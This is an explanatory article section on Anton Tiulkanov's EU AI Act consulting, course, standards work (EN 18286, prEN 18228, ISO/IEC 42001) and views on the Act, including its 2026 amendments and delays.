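The Bluesky posts do not identify any specific errors and refer readers to LinkedIn for the details, so they are not enough to check his corrections against the Act. The person behind the deletions may have realised that the guide was wrong, or may only have wanted to end a public argument. It is unclear whether DLA Piper withdrew or corrected the guide, and there is no known response from the firm. Tiulkanov had a commercial interest in the subject, having advertised his own course on the Act two days earlier.

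## Consulting, teaching and standards for the AI Act

The course Tiulkanov was advertising during the DLA Piper dispute is part of the consulting business he started after leaving the Council of Europe.

### Responsible Innovations

On The Data Diva Talks Privacy Podcast, Tiulkanov said his consulting focuses strongly on European rules, but he did not name any of his public or private clients.

He said that executives and board members first need an overview of what a regulation means for their strategy and products, and then want to know exactly what they can and cannot do. Compliance staff ask more about implementation. Some organisations also want a certificate in AI management, because large customers have begun to require one before buying services in sensitive areas.

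He wants organisations to ask whether a process makes sense before they automate it. His example was the polygraph, which he called unscientific and harmful. On that view, a police force should not buy AI to improve its lie-detector tests.

Voicebot listed him at the Center for International Intellectual Property Studies in 2023, but his 2025 Bluesky profile does not mention it, so that affiliation may have been short. By April 2026 he was affiliated with Responsible Innovations and ForHumanity Europe, according to the byline of *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a paper he wrote with Luca Nannini, Adam Leon Smith and six others. ForHumanity is a non-profit organisation that writes audit criteria for AI systems.

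### The AI Act course

Tiulkanov teaches mostly governance, risk and compliance professionals, whom he calls his "tribe". He admits they share a bias towards seeing risks rather than opportunities. In his experience, they mainly lack a structured way to deal with those risks.

In April 2025 Tiulkanov was offering early places for May or June. The latest cohort he is known to have announced, the fifth, was due to start in September. For that cohort he added AI-specific cybersecurity and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July. His posts do not give a price or student numbers.

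The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) pre-approved the course for 13 continuing-education credits. Members with an IAPP certificate need 20 credits every two years to keep it. The IAPP normally counts an hour of instruction as one credit, so the course probably lasts about 13 hours. Pre-approval does not mean that the IAPP agrees with the teacher's reading of the law.

Tiulkanov holds the IAPP's certificate in European privacy law. In June 2025, PECB, a private certification company, certified him as a lead implementer of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation.

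### The AI Act as a product safety law

Tiulkanov's central point about the AI Act is that it is a product safety law, which he says many people do not grasp at first. EU product safety laws state the result a manufacturer must achieve and leave the technical methods largely to standards. Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, shows how this works for a program that ranks job applicants:

1. **The law sets an essential requirement.** The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life. It has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as unfair rejection of older applicants, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 9 does not explain how to decide what is acceptable.
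2. **The Commission requests a standard.** It has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into technical specifications.
3. **Experts write it.** The two bodies' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is drafting a risk management standard called prEN 18228. The letters "prEN" mark a draft European standard, on which national standards bodies comment and vote.
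4. **The Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.** Without this step, the standard has no special legal effect.
5. **Providers who follow it gain a presumption of conformity.** Authorities must start from the assumption that the applicant-ranking program meets Article 9, as far as the standard covers it. They can still show that it does not.

The standard is voluntary, so a provider may use another method, but must then show without the presumption that its method satisfies the Act. The European Commission also states in its request that the presumption extends only to the requirements that a standard covers.

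*Making digital regulation work* (2025), an analysis of standards under the Act by Nannini, Tiulkanov and others, explains that lawmakers kept the high-risk requirements abstract on purpose, which makes them hard to implement without standards. It traces terms such as "provider", "conformity assessment" and "placing on the market" to the New Legislative Framework, the common structure behind more than 70 EU product laws on goods from toys to pressure vessels.

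"Product safety law" therefore describes the rules for high-risk systems well, but the Act also bans some practices, regulates general-purpose models and requires certain deployers to assess their systems' effect on fundamental rights. Those rights also make the standards harder to write. A laboratory can test whether a toy's paint contains lead, but no comparable test can settle whether a ranking program treats applicants fairly. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission's research centre found that no other product standards under the framework have had to incorporate fundamental rights in this way.

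The product model also assumes that a product stays much the same after sale or changes through distinct updates. A large enough unplanned change is a "substantial modification", and the provider must have the system assessed again. But AI agents can change gradually without an update, for example by building up memory or finding new ways to combine their tools. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch "the deepest structural tension in the current regulatory framework". They recommend regularly recording an agent's tools, memory and permissions so that the provider can compare the agent's behaviour with what was originally assessed.

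They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot meet the Act's requirements, and call this "the current legal position". The reasoning is sound, since a provider cannot vouch for behaviour it cannot detect. But the position is not yet "current", because the high-risk requirements did not apply in April 2026 and still do not.

### The standards and StandICT funding

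Tiulkanov joined JTC 21 as an independent expert around 2024. He said standards work was new to him and quite unlike drafting laws or advising companies. More than 1,000 experts take part in the committee's work, according to Nannini and colleagues.

StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme that pays European experts to work on digital standards, has supported two of his proposals. The first was for the risk and quality management standards at CEN-CENELEC. The second covered those two again and added guidance on ISO/IEC 42001. His StandICT.eu profile does not give the amounts or dates, but it lists four documents:

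| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 (formerly prEN 18286) | Quality management for providers, under Article 17 of the AI Act | Published in July 2026; harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management, under Article 9 | Working draft in early 2026, with completion planned for the end of the year |
| ISO/IEC 42003 | Guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001 | In development when the profile was written |
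| ISO/IEC 42001 handbook | Help for small and medium-sized companies | In development when the profile was written |

EN 18286 describes how a provider should organise its work so that its systems comply. The provider has to identify every essential requirement that applies to a system, choose a way to meet each one, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. A medical device maker can build this into its existing quality system.

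The standard was the first to be completed for the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval to June 2026 and notes that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed from the beginning. In *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standards bodies claimed that the standard "changes everything", which is too strong for a standard on one part of compliance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable as a harmonised standard in October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. Its legal benefit is less obvious than that of a risk management standard, because the Commission's request describes the presumption of conformity for Articles 9 to 15, and quality management is in Article 17.

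Progress on prEN 18228 has been slower. In early 2026 it had not reached public enquiry, when outsiders can read and comment on a draft, and more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of it were under review. CEN-CENELEC decided to let six delayed drafts, probably including this one, go straight to publication after a successful enquiry vote.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

Tiulkanov recommends ISO/IEC 42001 as a "solid foundation". The standard requires an organisation to understand the context in which it uses AI, assign responsibilities, identify the people with a stake in its systems and plan how to meet their needs. It is also useful outside Europe, and organisations can be certified to it. But he warns that it does not cover every EU requirement.

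A company with a certificate could, for instance, still lack the procedure that Article 17 requires for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The certificate also does not give the company a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that European bodies can adopt an international standard in full, but JTC 21 wrote a separate standard for quality management.

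Nannini and colleagues go further, arguing that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation, whereas EN 18286 manages risk to people outside it. This exaggerates the difference, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of how AI systems may affect individuals and society. But ISO/IEC 42001 does give the organisation more freedom to decide which risks it will accept. A recruitment firm might tolerate an error rate that rejected applicants would not, but under the AI Act it cannot decide what rate is acceptable based on its own business priorities.

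### Sensitive data and the correction of bias

A developer may need to know applicants' ethnic origin to find out whether a recruitment system disadvantages an ethnic group. The GDPR generally prohibits using such data, with exceptions, while the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for harmful bias and correct it. Many people told Tiulkanov that the two laws were in tension.

He disagrees, arguing that the GDPR sets the baseline and the AI Act adds further conditions for high-risk systems. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider could use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The provider had to restrict access to the sensitive data, not share it with third parties, and delete it once it had corrected the bias.

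As Tiulkanov also recognised, the Act added a permission as well as conditions. The GDPR allows the use of sensitive data for a substantial public interest if EU or national law provides for it. The AI Act was such a law, so it gave providers of high-risk systems a permission they would otherwise have struggled to find.

Developers of other systems did not have that permission, which Tiulkanov called a real challenge. They could ask each person for explicit consent, rely on data that people had clearly made public themselves, or find another law that allowed the use. None of these works well for a large training set. Oddly, developers of lower-risk systems therefore had less legal room to check for discrimination than developers of higher-risk ones.

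The Dutch legal scholars Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius saw a conflict in what Tiulkanov considers a gap. In *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (2023), written before the Act was final, they argued that the GDPR often prohibits organisations from using sensitive data to test AI for discrimination. They described a tension between privacy and non-discrimination policy and set out the arguments for and against a new exception. Their disagreement with Tiulkanov is partly about terminology. He is right that a provider of a high-risk system can obey both laws, but they explain better why the AI Act needed a special permission.

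*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which grew out of the Commission's November 2025 proposal, has since largely closed the gap. It extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Its example is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences, where bias could keep some groups from getting one. The same safeguards apply, and the use of sensitive data must be exceptional and strictly necessary, so a company still cannot collect data on its customers' religion merely because this might improve its product.

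### Reviewing decisions and overseeing systems

Tiulkanov also contrasts the two laws on human control. The GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on people, such as an automatic refusal of credit. These restrictions no longer apply if a person reviews each decision. He stresses that the review must be meaningful, so the reviewer has to consider the context and what the applicant has to say rather than simply approve every output.

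Tiulkanov said that for high-risk systems the AI Act requires people who can monitor the system as a whole, intervene, and decide not to use it where it makes no sense. It does not, he said, require someone to step in at every decision. He linked this to the Commission's expert group on AI, which distinguished a human "in the loop" of each decision from one "on the loop", who monitors operation, and one "in command", who decides whether and how to use the system.

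This rule of thumb is useful but has exceptions. The Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. Nannini and colleagues also argue that an agent may need human approval before an irreversible step, such as a payment, if the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable. A bank that uses AI to assess loans may have to satisfy both laws by having someone reconsider individual refusals and someone check whether refusals rise sharply in one district.

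Neither kind of control helps much if nobody can explain the output. Tiulkanov is sceptical of techniques that explain an output afterwards, because the explanation may be only a plausible justification. A person contesting a decision in court needs to know which factors actually led to it.

### The delay and the 2026 amendments

The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. In July 2025, as companies pressed for more time, Tiulkanov shared a Commission spokesperson's statement that there would be "no stop-the-clock", grace period or pause. On 19 November, the Commission proposed a delay. *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) reported that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the proposal. Three days later, Tiulkanov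 responded mainly with the joke about a "Digital Duobus", but added that the separate proposal for the AI Act was meant to pass faster.

In a paper published in April 2026, Tiulkanov, Nannini and their colleagues took the problem more seriously. They warned that from mid-2026 to late 2027, providers of AI agents would face binding requirements under the AI Act and the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products before the standards for either were ready. They advised companies to use the draft standards as a guide in the meantime, but not to rely on a presumption of conformity.

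The EU adopted the amendments on 8 July 2026, giving late standards as one reason for them. The new deadlines are those in Parliament's position, as reported in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

The delay gives the standards writers more than a year to finish before the first high-risk deadline. But Soares (2026) pointed out in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the Act is not retroactive, so some sensitive systems could escape its rules permanently. A company that puts a recruitment system on the market before December 2027 may never have to meet the high-risk requirements unless it significantly changes the system's design. The Good Lobby, a civil society organisation,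 argued that a delay is not a solution and that the changes may have made the rules more complicated.

The amendments also changed several rules that a course on the Act has to cover. They ban AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images of real people, and systems that lack adequate safeguards and foreseeably produce such material. They narrow the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. Employers no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must take measures to help them learn. This could reduce demand for general AI training, though probably less for a specialist course like Tiulkanov's.

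### Overlapping interests

Tiulkanov helps write the standards, teaches compliance and sells advice on it. Such overlaps are common in standardisation, which depends on experts from the field, many of them employed by companies that the standards will affect. He may still have a commercial advantage. Outsiders could not read most of the January 2026 drafts that Nannini and colleagues worked from, and an adviser who knows a draft can prepare clients for it earlier than a competitor can.

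Several safeguards limit this. The drafts are confidential, so the paper quotes clauses only from the quality management standard, which had already been through public enquiry. For the other drafts, it describes the subject matter and bases its analysis on the text of the Act. No single expert can decide what a standard contains, because national bodies vote on it and the Commission assesses it before giving it legal effect.

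Tiulkanov discloses the three roles at the top of his Bluesky profile. The paper's byline names his consultancy, and a footnote adds that his views are not necessarily those of ForHumanity Europe. The funded work could reduce some companies' need for consultants, since his StandICT.eu profile says it should make compliance simpler and cheaper, especially for small companies.
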